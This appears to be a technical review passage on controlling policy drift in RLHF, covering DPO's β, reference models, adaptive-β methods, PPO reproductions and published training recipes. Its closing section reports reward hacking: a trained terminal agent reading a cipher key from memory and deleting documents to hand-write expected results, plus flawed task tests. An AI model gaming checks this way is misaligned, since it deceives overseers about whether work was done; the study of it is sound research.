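With β at its usual default of 0.1, DPO halved the model's accuracy. The largest β tested gave the best DPO result, so an even larger value might have done better. None of the DPO runs matched plain supervised fine-tuning on pass@1.

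The choice of β can also affect which method scores higher in a comparison. ORPO, which uses no reference model, scored 14.7% on AlpacaEval under similar conditions. That beats Zephyr's DPO model at β = 0.1 (13.4%), but not Liu and colleagues' DPO run at β = 0.01.

Common training statistics would not have revealed the sharp drop in text quality at low β. For Tulu 2, the implicit reward ranked 75% to 78% of validation pairs correctly at every β, including the one that produced degenerate text. At that β, the policy's own probabilities ranked 68% of pairs correctly, the highest for this measure in the sweep. Developers therefore have to generate text and judge it to find out whether β is too low.

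### Why the best values differ by a factor of 500

Length normalisation doesn't explain this gap, although it can make two values of β with similar effects look far apart. Both studies used the ordinary loss, which sums the log-ratios over a response. Under this loss, a preference probability of 90% requires a margin of 220 nats at β = 0.01 but only 0.44 nats at β = 5. The loss therefore let the best model in one study move far from its reference, but put little pressure on the best model in the other to move at all.

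#### Label noise

Hiss and colleagues suspect that noisy labels are the cause. On the easy sums, the model's rankings of its own answers had an average correlation of only 0.15 with those of a 30-billion-parameter judge, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They didn't test this explanation by repeating the sweep with cleaner labels.

In theory, label noise alone shouldn't require a larger β. Suppose 99% of people prefer one response, and 30% of labels are then flipped at random. The share of labels in its favour drops to about 70%, and the margin that minimises the loss at β = 0.1 drops from 46 nats to 8, so the loss already adjusts for the noise. This works only if the model learns what many similar pairs have in common. If it instead memorises a single label for each pair over four epochs, it fits every pair as if everyone agreed on the label, and a larger β then limits how far the wrong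 labels can move the policy.

UltraFeedback also has unclear labels. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, found that the two answers have equal scores in about 17% of its pairs. Liu and colleagues' best β values on that dataset were still very small, so this much ambiguity doesn't require a higher β. Nath and colleagues argue that DPO underfits near-ties whatever β is. When people are evenly split on a pair, the best margin is log(1)/β, which is zero for every β, so the policy keeps the reference model's odds between the two answers, which seems right for a true tie.

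Another result weakens the noise explanation. Hiss and colleagues also trained the same base model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using randomly ranked pairs. The trained model scored 67.7% and the base model 67.8%, so random labels can be harmless when the other settings are suitable.

#### How far apart the answers are

UltraFeedback's pairs come from different models and often differ clearly in quality. In the easy sums, both answers came from one model and both were right, so the model had little to learn from DPO and most of the drift only did harm. When Hiss and colleagues instead paired correct answers with incorrect ones on harder sums, DPO raised pass@1 to between 30% and 35% on the same test. The training questions in that experiment were also closer to the test questions, so the pairs don't explain all of the improvement.

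The tests also differ. A judge may like a chat model's new style, but similar drift could ruin a calculation, which has only one right answer. Mistral's answers were 75% longer after DPO at β = 0.01, and its AlpacaEval score still doubled. Liu and colleagues traced the extra length to the token that ends a response, which DPO made much less likely, especially at small β. The quality gap within pairs and the kind of test together seem a better explanation than noise, but checking this would require running both kinds of test on models trained on each kind of pair.

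#### The reference model

Using a different reference model can change the best β by a factor of 100. Liu and colleagues trained the same Mistral model with four references: its own SFT version, a copy they had already trained with DPO, a stronger Mistral model (v0.2) built on the same base, and the much larger Llama 3 70B. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval scores.

| β | Own SFT model | DPO-trained copy | Mistral v0.2 | Llama 3 70B |
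|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | | 15.20% | 18.74% | 13.29% |
| 1 | | 16.75% | 20.25% | 9.59% |
| 0.1 | 14.03% | 14.99% | 19.58% | 10.99% |
| 0.01 | 16.25% | 15.07% | 17.18% | 15.37% |
| 0.005 | 12.36% | 14.80% | 15.34% | 11.70% |

Mistral did best at β = 0.01 with its own SFT model as the reference, and at β = 1 with either the DPO-trained copy or Mistral v0.2. This makes sense because a large β keeps the policy close to the reference's odds, which is worthwhile when the reference is a better model. Part of the gain probably comes from imitating the reference. Mistral v0.2 scores 20.55%, and no model trained against it beat that score. The model trained against the DPO-trained copy beat its reference by only half a point.

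A stronger reference model doesn't always give better results. Llama 3 70B scores 34.40%, yet it was the worst of the four references at β = 0.1. For Tulu 2 the order was reversed. Llama 3 helped slightly, with a best score of 11.17% at β = 1, while Mistral v0.2 led to degenerate text at β = 0.1 and below. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to resemble the model being trained, for instance by sharing its base model. The Tulu 2 results fit this explanation because Tulu 2 comes from Llama 2, but results from two models are weak evidence for a general rule.

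They also removed the reference model and used β × log π(y|x) as the implicit reward, which corresponds to reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness in place of the KL penalty. The best β was 100, ten thousand times the best value for ordinary DPO on the same model and data. With that β, the score was only 12.84%, and the answers were more than three times as long as the SFT model's.

However, the choice of reference model can't explain the gap between Liu and colleagues' main sweep and the sums if both used the starting model as the reference. Hiss and colleagues mention no other reference model.

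### Overoptimisation within a DPO run

DPO can overoptimise even though it has no separate reward model. According to Lee and colleagues, *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization in direct alignment algorithms*, a 2024 paper by Rafailov and others, found that the quality of models trained with DPO or its relatives commonly rose and then fell as they moved away from the reference. Gold scores followed a similar pattern in Gao and colleagues' experiments with PPO. The decline can happen during training at a fixed β, so choosing a sensible β doesn't prevent it if training goes on for too long.

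The TR-DPO paper, which introduces a variant of DPO that updates the reference model during training, attributes the problem to the loss flattening as the margins grow. For a pair on which the model is 50% confident, the loss's curvature is proportional to 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. At 99% confidence it is proportional to 0.99 × 0.01, which is about 25 times smaller. Where the loss is this flat, it does little to keep a well-fitted pair's probabilities from changing, so updates for other pairs can shift them.

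How soon quality stops improving depends on the data. In Hiss and colleagues' runs on the harder sums, pass@1 levelled off halfway through training when they picked the correct and incorrect answers at random, and about three quarters of the way through when they used the model's own judgements to pick them. In both cases the margin between preferred and rejected answers kept growing until training ended, so a growing margin alone doesn't justify further training.

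Liu and colleagues' results at β = 0.1 suggest that late training isn't always harmful. Zephyr's developers kept the final checkpoint, after three epochs, because they thought the overfitting did no damage. Liu and colleagues used the same recipe but chose checkpoints by validation loss, and their model scored 14.0% to Zephyr's 13.4%. For Tulu 2 the corresponding figures were 9.4% and 9.2%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The choice of checkpoint could matter more with a smaller β, which lets the margins grow further.

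### Changing β by batch or by pair

If the best β depends on the data, one value may not suit every pair in a dataset. Several methods therefore adjust β automatically, but they differ in which pairs they give a larger β.

β-DPO, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, sets β for each batch. It keeps a running average of the implicit reward margins and raises β when a batch's margins are larger than usual. The idea is that a large margin marks an easy pair with little left to teach, so the policy should move cautiously.

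Lee and colleagues' method, ε-DPO, sets β for each pair by asking whether a slightly different β would separate the two responses better. Training a second model to find out would be far too expensive. Instead, the method uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which implies that the optimum at a slightly smaller β lies a little further from the reference in the same direction. It estimates this policy by extrapolating the logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities:

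logits at β/(1 + ε) ≈ (1 + ε) × policy logits − ε × reference logits

A matching formula with the signs of ε reversed gives the policy at β/(1 − ε). If the preferred response's advantage in log-probability grows steadily as β falls, the pair gets the smaller β. If the advantage grows as β rises, the pair gets the larger β. Otherwise β doesn't change. The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next batch. DPO already computes both sets of logits, so the test needs no extra passes through either model.

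For a small ε, the test has a simple form. Let K(w) be the KL divergence of the policy from the reference at each token position, summed along the preferred response, and K(l) the same sum along the rejected one. Differentiating the formula shows that β falls for a pair when

m > K(w) − K(l)

where m is the pair's margin. A long preferred response tends to have a large K(w), so ε-DPO is more likely to raise β when the preferred response is much longer than the rejected one. On average, Lee and colleagues found that the pairs due for a larger β had smaller margins, which is the opposite of β-DPO's rule. They also give an example in which a large margin is a bad guide. A user asks about the singer Bessie Smith, and the preferred answer offers only some links. β-DPO would treat this doubtful label as an easy, high-quality pair.

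Lee and colleagues compared these methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model:

| Method | What changes during training | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | AlpacaEval, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Nothing | 40.3% | 37.9% |
| β-DPO | β, by batch | 43.4% | 38.2% |
| TR-DPO, two versions | The reference | 42.8% and 43.5% | 47.2% and 46.8% |
| ε-DPO | β, by pair and over time | 46.4% | 44.9% |

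ε-DPO scored 6 points higher than DPO with a fixed β, and nearly 9 points higher on a Mistral model. But Lee and colleagues ran only ε-DPO themselves, searching four learning rates and three values of ε, and copied the other scores from earlier reports. Oddly, β-DPO and ε-DPO both beat ordinary DPO even though they change β in opposite ways. One possible reason is that the fixed-β baseline was not well tuned.

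It is also doubtful that ε-DPO's gain comes from giving pairs different values of β. Lee and colleagues used ε = 0.01, so within a batch no pair's β differs from the shared value by more than about 1%. The shared value can change far more over a run. One pass through 60,000 pairs in batches of 128 takes about 470 updates. If ε-DPO lowers β for 60% of pairs and raises it for 40% throughout, the shared value falls from 0.010 to about 0.004. ε-DPO may therefore work mainly as a schedule that changes β for all pairs together. Training ordinary DPO with the same β schedule would test this.

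A fairer comparison used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about dialogues. Lee and colleagues trained each method at β = 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 with the same learning rate, and plotted win rate against KL divergence. ε-DPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's. TR-DPO drifted further than both DPO and ε-DPO and couldn't match ε-DPO's win rate at the same KL, which fits the earlier point that a moving reference model doesn't limit total drift.

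SP²DPO fixes each pair's β before training. He and colleagues asked three commercial language models to rate how large the difference in quality is between the two responses and how confident they are that the label is right, both from 0 to 1. Then

β for the pair = 0.03 + 0.27 × size of the difference × confidence

A difference of 0.8 with a confidence of 0.9 gives a β of 0.22. In the default version, each annotator answers three differently worded questions. The median of its answers determines its β, and the final β is the average over the annotators. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval scores after training on UltraFeedback.

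| Model | Before DPO | Random β for each pair | Best fixed β of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 | SP²DPO, default | SP²DPO, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.81% | 6.02% | 7.45% | 6.82% | 7.55% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.96% | 39.35% | 41.08% | 41.02% | 42.15% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.68% | | 32.57% | | 31.23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.65% | 32.02% | 34.80% | 34.19% | 34.19% |

The default version of SP²DPO scored below the best fixed β on all three models with a result for it. The best version scored above the best fixed β on two of four models, by 0.1 and 1.1 points. He and colleagues chose that version from at least nine combinations of annotator and prompt by its score on the benchmark itself, but they tried only three fixed values of β. The lowest of these was 0.1, well above the values that did best for Liu and colleagues on the same dataset. On this evidence, SP²DPO roughly matches a coarse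 search over β. It avoids repeating that search for each new model but requires annotating about 60,000 pairs.

The formula also has a flaw in long runs, because a large β strengthens a pair's updates only early on. Once a trivial pair with β = 0.03 and an important pair with β = 0.3 both have margins above about 10 nats, the trivial pair has the larger gradient multiplier, so the least important pairs could end up moving the policy furthest.

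### β compared with the other settings

In the experiment that varied both β and the reference model, Mistral's score depended more on the reference. At β = 0.1, changing the reference moved the score between 11.0% and 19.6%, a range of 8.6 points. With Mistral's own SFT model as the reference, varying β between 0.005 and 0.1 moved the score by at most 3.9 points. Tuning only β would have missed the largest gain in the experiment. The comparison depends on which options the researchers included, and a β low enough to cause degenerate text would affect the score more than almost any other choice.

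The source of the preferences can matter as much as β. On GSM8K, Hiss and colleagues' model scored 67.7% when they ranked the pairs at random, 69.3% when the model ranked its own answers, and 75.5% when the 30-billion-parameter judge ranked them. Changing only the ranking moved the score by nearly 8 points, about as much as the 8.5 points from changing β on the sums, though the two tasks differ in difficulty.

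Evidence on the learning rate is more indirect. In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues started every ε-DPO run at β = 0.01 and tried learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. The best rate was 3 × 10⁻⁷ for Mistral and 7 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama 3, a difference of more than a factor of two at the same initial β. This doesn't show how much the wrong rate would have reduced performance.

The DPO gradient weights each pair by σ(−β × m), where m is the pair's margin. Adam largely cancels the gradient's other factor of β, so β should affect training mainly through this weight. At a margin of 20 nats, the weight is 0.45 for β = 0.01 and 0.495 for β = 0.001, so two runs at these values should look much alike up to that point. At β = 0.5, the weight at the same margin is 0.00005, and the pair stops having much effect well before then. The learning rate and the number of epochs should therefore matter most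 when β is small.

Testing this requires a grid that crosses β with the learning rate and the number of epochs. Liu and colleagues, Hiss and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues don't report one. Hiss and colleagues came closest, with a search that covered three learning rates and up to four epochs, but every row of their β sweep uses the same learning rate and four epochs. The poor result at β = 0.1 might therefore mean that β was too small, or that four epochs at that learning rate were too many for a small β.

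Such a grid would be most useful if it also included each run's drift on freshly generated text and several seeds per setting. If runs with the same drift were equally good, then β, the learning rate and the number of epochs would be three ways of choosing a stopping point, as the KL coefficient mostly was in Gao and colleagues' experiments. If a larger β gave better models at the same drift, it would have a benefit that early stopping can't provide.

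## Reproductions and direct comparisons of PPO and DPO

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced Stiennon and colleagues' work on summarising Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four seeds for each size, which shows how far the training settings determine the result. They also released the code, models and logs.

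The reproduction used one learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the reward model and PPO, whereas the original team had searched for a rate at each stage. PPO used a KL coefficient of 0.05 and a clip range of 0.2, with four updates on each batch of 512 responses. Each run used a million responses, or about 7,800 updates. GPT-3.5 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones and chose those of the best 6.9-billion-parameter model nearly 80% of the time. PPO's summaries were longer than the SFT models', and longer summaries won more often, but PPO also did better than SFT at every length.

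### Details that affect drift

Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so the same model gives the same token a slightly different probability each time. If a token's log-probability rises by 0.3 between generation and the first update, its probability ratio is e^0.3, or 1.35, which is outside a clip range of 0.2 even though the policy has not changed. The same noise would affect the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues therefore turned dropout off at every stage.

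Like the InstructGPT team, they shifted the reward model's scores so that human-written text averaged zero, which did not change the spread of the scores. On validation data, the standard deviation was 1.7 for the smallest reward model, 1.4 for the middle one and 1.9 for the largest. Under the optimal policy at β = 0.05, a response that scores one standard deviation above another therefore has a log-ratio 33, 27 or 38 nats higher, respectively, so the same β was not equally strict at the three sizes.

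Such a shift usually doesn't change the best policy, but it does here because of how the code treats unfinished summaries. The reward model learned to score a summary only at its end marker, so a summary that reaches the 53-token limit without one has no valid score, and the code gives it −1 instead. This is a penalty only if finished summaries score higher. In two printed examples, the largest reward model gives the SFT model's finished summaries −3.4 and −4.0, and the PPO model's 2.9 and 1.3. With scores like these, −1 would reward the SFT model for not finishing and penalize the PPO model for it.

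Reward whitening is an optional step that rescales the rewards in each batch:

whitened reward = (reward − m) / s + m

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the token rewards, which already include the KL penalty, so dividing by s keeps the balance between the score and the penalty. But the formula also adds m × (1 − 1/s) to every token's reward, which can change how long the policy's answers are. Suppose every summary has 30 tokens, a final score of 2 and a negligible KL penalty. Then m is 0.067 and s is 0.36, so the formula scales the final score up to about 5.6 and subtracts about 0.12 from every token's reward. Ten extra tokens lower the total reward by the equivalent of 0.43 points of the original score. This may help explain why whitening made the summaries shorter in Huang and colleagues' runs. Whitening also lowered the win rate, though summaries of the same length did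 about equally well with and without it.

### Two runs that succeeded on the objective

Two of the four PPO runs at 1 billion parameters reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats from the SFT model. They got a higher penalised reward than the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Huang and colleagues read the summaries and found long strings of words with no spaces between them.

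The KL penalty was working in these runs. At β = 0.05, it subtracts 2.5 points of reward for a drift of 50 nats and 4.25 points for a drift of 85 nats. The reward model's scores rose by more than that, so the drift increased the total reward that the optimiser was maximising. A controller like Ziegler and colleagues', with a target of 10 nats, would have raised β long before the drift reached 50 nats.

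The reward model was probably the weak point. At this size it agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, which is worse than guessing, while the two larger reward models agreed on 73% and 77%. Its accuracy on human labels could not be used to predict which runs would fail, because it was nearly the same for all four seeds, with a mean of 62.8% and a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

The KL figure also would not have been enough to identify a failure, though a high KL is a good reason to read the output. Song and colleagues' DPO models had almost as high a KL on the same kind of summaries, and GPT-4 still preferred their output more than 40% of the time.

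### DPO under the same settings

Huang and colleagues also trained DPO models on the reward model's data, in the same order and with the same learning rate, batch size and single epoch. They set β to 0.05 to match PPO's KL coefficient. This match is more meaningful than most such matches because subtracting a constant from the reward keeps it on the Bradley–Terry scale, where the KL coefficient and β correspond.

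On the validation data, DPO's implicit reward matched the labellers' choice less often than the reward model did, at every model size and with every seed. This data is a demanding test because it compares 241 pairings of summary-writing models, while the training data compares 47. So DPO's implicit reward apparently generalised less well to unfamiliar summaries.

Huang and colleagues suspect that DPO has the harder optimisation problem, because a reward model can change its score through one final layer, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens. At β = 0.05, a 90% preference needs a margin of 44 nats, or about 1.4 nats per token over a summary of typical length. But this can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy depends only on which response has the higher implicit reward, so a margin of 1 nat counts as much as one of 44.

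The result is also weak evidence about which method produces better summaries, because Huang and colleagues give no win rates for the DPO models and didn't tune DPO's learning rate separately.

### Comparisons that tuned both methods

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that PPO did better than DPO in experiments on dialogue, safety and code. The experiments also included an iterative version of DPO, which generates new responses with the latest model, labels them with a reward model or code tests, and trains again.

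| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Share of answers that are safe | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Programming contests, problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

In the dialogue test, GPT-4 compared PPO directly with ordinary DPO on 100 prompts and preferred PPO on 42 and DPO on 30, with 28 ties. A gap of that size could be chance. The contest result is much clearer, but the two methods were trained on different programs. PPO was trained on programs it generated itself, with a reward for each one that passed the tests, while DPO was trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. The DPO model began to write meaningless code within one epoch.

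Xu and colleagues tested three changes to PPO: normalising the advantages, using larger batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of introductory programming problems before PPO, 18.0% after basic PPO, and 44.4% after PPO with all three changes. Testing only basic PPO would have suggested that PPO does harm. Because the reference model moves, the KL penalty in the best version doesn't measure drift from the SFT model.

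For DPO, they tried several batch sizes and ways of filtering the data, but report only one learning rate, 10⁻⁶. They also varied β for both methods, on dialogue and on programming problems with a 13-billion-parameter model:

| β | PPO, dialogue | DPO, dialogue | PPO, code | DPO, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.705 | | 13.0% | |
| 0.05 | 0.720 | 0.609 | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.718 | 0.611 | 15.1% | 12.0% |
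| 0.2 | 0.629 | 0.597 | 14.9% | 12.3% |

DPO's results hardly changed over this range of β, and it did worse than PPO at every value. But the lowest value tested was 0.05, well above the 0.01 to 0.02 that worked best in Liu and colleagues' main sweep on chat data. On dialogue, PPO did nearly as well with no KL penalty as with the best one. One likely reason is that Xu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best validation score, which could come from before any decline in performance.

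The starting model affected DPO's results far more than β did. DPO solved 0.24% of the programming problems when the reference was a 13-billion-parameter code model without supervised fine-tuning, and 12.8% when the reference was fine-tuned. The same change raised PPO's solve rate from 13.8% to 15.1%. On safety, a reference fine-tuned on safe answers raised DPO's share of safe answers from 55.4% to 71.8%, while PPO's was above 99% either way.

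By contrast, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) gave every algorithm the same tuning budget and found DPO, but not PPO, among the best methods. Each algorithm's search covered three settings with three values each. The comparison included more than 3,500 models of 2 billion parameters each, trained to summarise posts or to be helpful and harmless.

PPO has more settings to search than DPO, so an equal number of runs can tune it less thoroughly. Spangher and colleagues varied PPO's learning rate, its KL weight and one other setting, but not its clip range. Their judge was a 7-billion-parameter model that they estimate is right about 70% of the time. They suggest that PPO performs worse because it both restricts each update and ties the policy to the SFT model. This is possible, but they didn't test it by running PPO without the clip.

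Their version of DPO also collects new preferences during training, which may account for much of the disagreement with Xu and colleagues. In the dialogue experiment, training on fresh responses closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. PPO and ordinary DPO differ in the source of their training text as well as in their loss, and the source may matter more. But iterative DPO still did badly on code, where the tests gave it nearly perfect labels, so fresh responses don't explain the whole gap.

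Spangher and colleagues summarise earlier comparisons from the Tulu project as showing a slight advantage for PPO on several benchmarks, but with limited tuning.

### Does having fewer settings make results more repeatable?

DPO has far fewer settings than PPO. The count below uses the settings Huang and colleagues list for their runs, with the optimiser and its learning rate counted as one.

| Part of training | PPO pipeline | DPO |
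|---|---|---|
| Tie to the reference | KL coefficient | β |
| Use of each batch | Clip range, updates per batch, number of minibatches | |
| Length and pace of training | Number of responses, optimiser, schedule, batch size | Epochs, optimiser, schedule, batch size |
| Value function and advantages | Discount factor, smoothing factor, weight of the value loss, whether to clip it, its clip range | |
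| Generation | Sampling temperature | |
| Reward model | Epochs, optimiser, schedule, batch size | |
| Total | 18 | 5 |

β is one of five even on DPO's short list, and the list leaves out the choice of reference model and the source of the pairs. PPO's list leaves out whitening, the score for unfinished answers and the form of the KL estimate. A long list need not be a problem if the defaults work. Huang and colleagues searched no learning rates at all, and their larger models still did well.

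Evidence on how much results vary between random seeds doesn't clearly favour DPO. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K's school mathematics problems with DPO, several related methods and versions of GRPO, but reported no results for PPO. One of the GRPO versions, SGRPO, generates new answers throughout training and had no KL penalty in this study.

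| Method | Parameters | Seeds | Mean accuracy | Reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGRPO | 1.5 billion | 3 | 58.0% | 0.57 points |
| DPO | 1.5 billion | 3 | 49.1% | 0.61 points |
| DPO, separate set of runs | 1.5 billion | 5 | 49.8% | 2.27 points |
| β-DPO | 1.5 billion | 5 | 45.8% | 4.31 points |
| DPO | 3 billion | 2 | 14.4% | 2.01 points |

Across three seeds each, the results of SGRPO and DPO varied by about the same amount, even though SGRPO also generates responses at random during training. β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch, varied nearly twice as much as ordinary DPO. The two DPO runs at 3 billion parameters scored 12.4% and 16.5%. The reported standard deviation is half the gap between these scores, while the usual formula for small samples would give 2.8 points.

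The five-seed figures should be read with some caution. Li reports that for 12 of the 20 losses tested, every seed ended training with the same loss value, yet accuracy varies somewhat across seeds for all 20. Identical training should give identical answers here, because the evaluation always takes the model's most likely token.

If the spread of 2.27 points is right, the difference between two five-seed averages would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so five seeds aren't enough to detect small improvements. None of the 19 alternative losses was significantly better than DPO after correction for multiple comparisons, not even ORPO, which scored 4.1 points higher. The experiment therefore can't show that the losses are equally good. The same uncertainty applies to many published gains from adjusting β, which are often a point or two from a single run.

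Li also found a bug that can completely hide the spread between seeds. Identical results from different seeds are more likely to come from a bug than from a stable method. In this case, a PyTorch component that shuffles training data uses seed 0 by default, and the training code didn't pass it a different one. Before the fix, DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds. After the fix, the average was 49.08%.

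PPO can fail severely, as the two runs at 1 billion parameters show. DPO has failed just as badly when its data or reference model didn't suit the model being trained, and repeating such a run with more seeds may give the same bad result each time. Removing PPO's extra settings eliminates some ways to fail, but it also makes the result depend more on the preference pairs and the reference model, which papers don't always describe as settings.

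### What a paper must report

To repeat another team's drift control, researchers need its settings, the drift it measured, and examples of the text.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact reference model, and whether it changes during training | Drift has no meaning without its starting point |
| β, and whether DPO's loss sums or averages over tokens | The same number can differ in strength by the length of a response |
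| For PPO, the KL estimator, where the code adds it, and the library's version | Some combinations don't restrain the policy |
| The spread of the rewards, any whitening, and the score for unfinished answers | These decide what a given KL coefficient is worth |
| The clip range, updates per batch, and source of the old probabilities | These limit the change in each batch |
| Learning rate, schedule, batch size, length of training, and rule for choosing a checkpoint | These decide where a run stops |
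| For DPO, which models wrote the pairs and who or what labelled them | The loss only sees these responses |
| Measured drift in nats on new responses, with their average length and the sampling temperature | This lets another team check that it has applied the same restraint |
| The result of every seed, including failed runs | An average of good runs hides the risk of a bad one |
| Every value tried for each setting, for each method compared | This shows whether the baseline had a fair chance |

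*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) states that the team chose settings and checkpoints for DPO and PPO by win rate on held-out prompts, without using the final test scores, and its charts show the spread over three seeds. Spangher and colleagues list 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ as the learning rates they searched, but their published best settings include 5 × 10⁻⁷, so a reader can't tell which algorithms were tried with that extra value.

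Releasing the runs themselves is even better, because readers will have questions that no list covers. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) comes with scores on eleven benchmarks for checkpoints from all its Qwen3 and Llama DPO runs. Training took about 8,454 H100 hours and evaluation another 3,395, so few teams could repeat the work. Huang and colleagues released logs for all four seeds at each model size, so anyone can see when the two failed runs began to drift.

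## The settings that developers publish

Few developers' reports contain everything on that list, but they show how a team limited drift in a run it was satisfied with. These choices have changed since 2019. Early runs adjusted the KL coefficient to reach a target drift, and later ones used a small fixed coefficient. Many teams then moved to DPO. Since 2025, several training recipes that use verifiable rewards have dropped the KL penalty.

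### Recipes from 2019 to 2026

The older recipes in the table below all use preferences for training, while the newer ones rely mainly on verifiable rewards. *DAPO* (2025) covers a 32-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes an open model with 744 billion parameters. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2 to 27 billion parameters to complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal.

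| Recipe | Method | Source of the reward | KL coefficient or DPO β | Limit on each batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019, sentiment | PPO | Reward model | Adjusted to reach 10 nats | Clip |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019, summaries | PPO | Reward model | 0.1 for news, 0.03 for Reddit | Clip |
| Zephyr and Tulu 2, 2023 | DPO | Preference pairs | β = 0.1, not length-normalised | None |
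| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | PPO | Reward model | 0.05 | Clip at 0.2 |
| *DAPO*, 2025 | Modified GRPO | Correct answers | None | Clip at 0.2 down and 0.28 up |
| *Scaling Up RL*, 2025 | Modified GRPO | Correct answers and tests | 0.0001, with resets of the reference | Clip at 0.2 down and 0.4 up |
| *GLM-5*, 2026, reasoning stage | Modified GRPO | Pass-or-fail judgements | None | Clip at 0.2 down and 0.28 up |
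| Ivison and colleagues, 2026 | DPPO | Tests of the finished task | None | Change of 0.1 in a token's probability |

The coefficients in the table are on different scales. Huang and colleagues subtract the penalty from the reward, so a token's advantage includes the penalties on the tokens after it. The NVIDIA team uses the k3 estimator in the loss, where each token has only its own penalty. A coefficient of 0.0001 in the loss is therefore even weaker, compared with 0.05 in the reward, than it looks. The learning rates given here vary less: 3 × 10⁻⁶ for Huang and colleagues, 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the NVIDIA team and 10⁻⁶ for Ivison and colleagues.

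Some published numbers are easy to misread. *GLM-5* lists a β of 2, which limits how much a token's probability may differ between the program that generates text and the program that computes gradients. This β is unrelated to the reference policy. *GLM-5* also describes its reasoning stage as entirely on-policy. If that means one update per batch, the clip range in the table has almost no effect.

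### Why agreement between recipes proves little

Developers choose these settings together. Ivison and colleagues used DPPO, many attempts per task and a more precise number format in the model's last layer, all to keep training stable. A KL coefficient of zero that works alongside those measures might fail without them.

Teams also copy settings from one another. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) takes its algorithm and both clip limits from DAPO, and *GLM-5* uses the same two limits. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training on very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the KL term. When several recipes share a setting, one team may have chosen it and the others trusted that choice.

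Most reports give only the final value, so readers can't tell whether the team tried others. *Scaling Up RL* does include some sweeps, in which a lower clip limit of 0.2 did better than 0.1, and an upper limit of 0.4 gave the best validation scores. The leading closed developers publish little about how they train their current models, so the table mostly describes open models and research projects, and may not represent the settings used to train the strongest models.

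### The reasons for dropping the penalty

*DAPO* argues that the KL penalty is unnecessary when a model is learning to write long chains of reasoning, because the model may move a long way from where it started. In ordinary preference training, the aim is to change the model's behaviour without moving far from the initial model. *GLM-5* gives a more practical reason, that removing the penalty speeds up improvement, but its account of the reasoning stage doesn't compare runs with and without the penalty.

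The large drift that *DAPO* cites doesn't by itself make a limit unnecessary, since gibberish is also far from the initial model. The drift is acceptable because of the reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and −1 otherwise. Repeating "easily easily easily" can fool a sentiment classifier but won't solve a competition problem. *DAPO* says it uses this rule because learned reward models can be exploited.

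The penalty is also larger when the model has to learn a new way of writing. Suppose a habit of checking its own work adds 200 nats to a response's log-ratio, and a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. With a coefficient of 0.05, the penalty lowers the reward by 10 points, and no gain in accuracy could make up for that. With a coefficient of 0.001, it lowers the reward by 0.2, so the habit is worth learning if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. This is a good reason for a very small coefficient, though it doesn't show that zero is best.

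*Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports a smaller experiment in which the KL penalty made relatively little difference for all the algorithms tested. Whether it raised or lowered scores depended on the algorithm. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO and no KL penalty improved from 41.5% to 54.0% on average across five mathematics benchmarks.

#### Checks can be wrong too

A verifiable reward is only as good as its check. Ivison and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to look for faults in the 14,601 terminal tasks they had generated:

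| Judgement | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| The test doesn't fully check the result | 76.4% |
| The answer or the tests are visible to the model | 10.9% |
| No fault found | 7.7% |
| Other faults | 5.0% |

These labels come from one language model, and a model won't always learn to exploit an incomplete test. Even so, most of these rewards were imperfect proxies. The trained 9-billion-parameter model also cheated at least twice in a light check of its benchmark runs. In one task it read a cipher's secret key out of memory instead of attacking the cipher. In another it deleted the documents it was supposed to process, made empty replacements and wrote the expected results by hand. Both attempts failed the benchmark's tests and scored zero.

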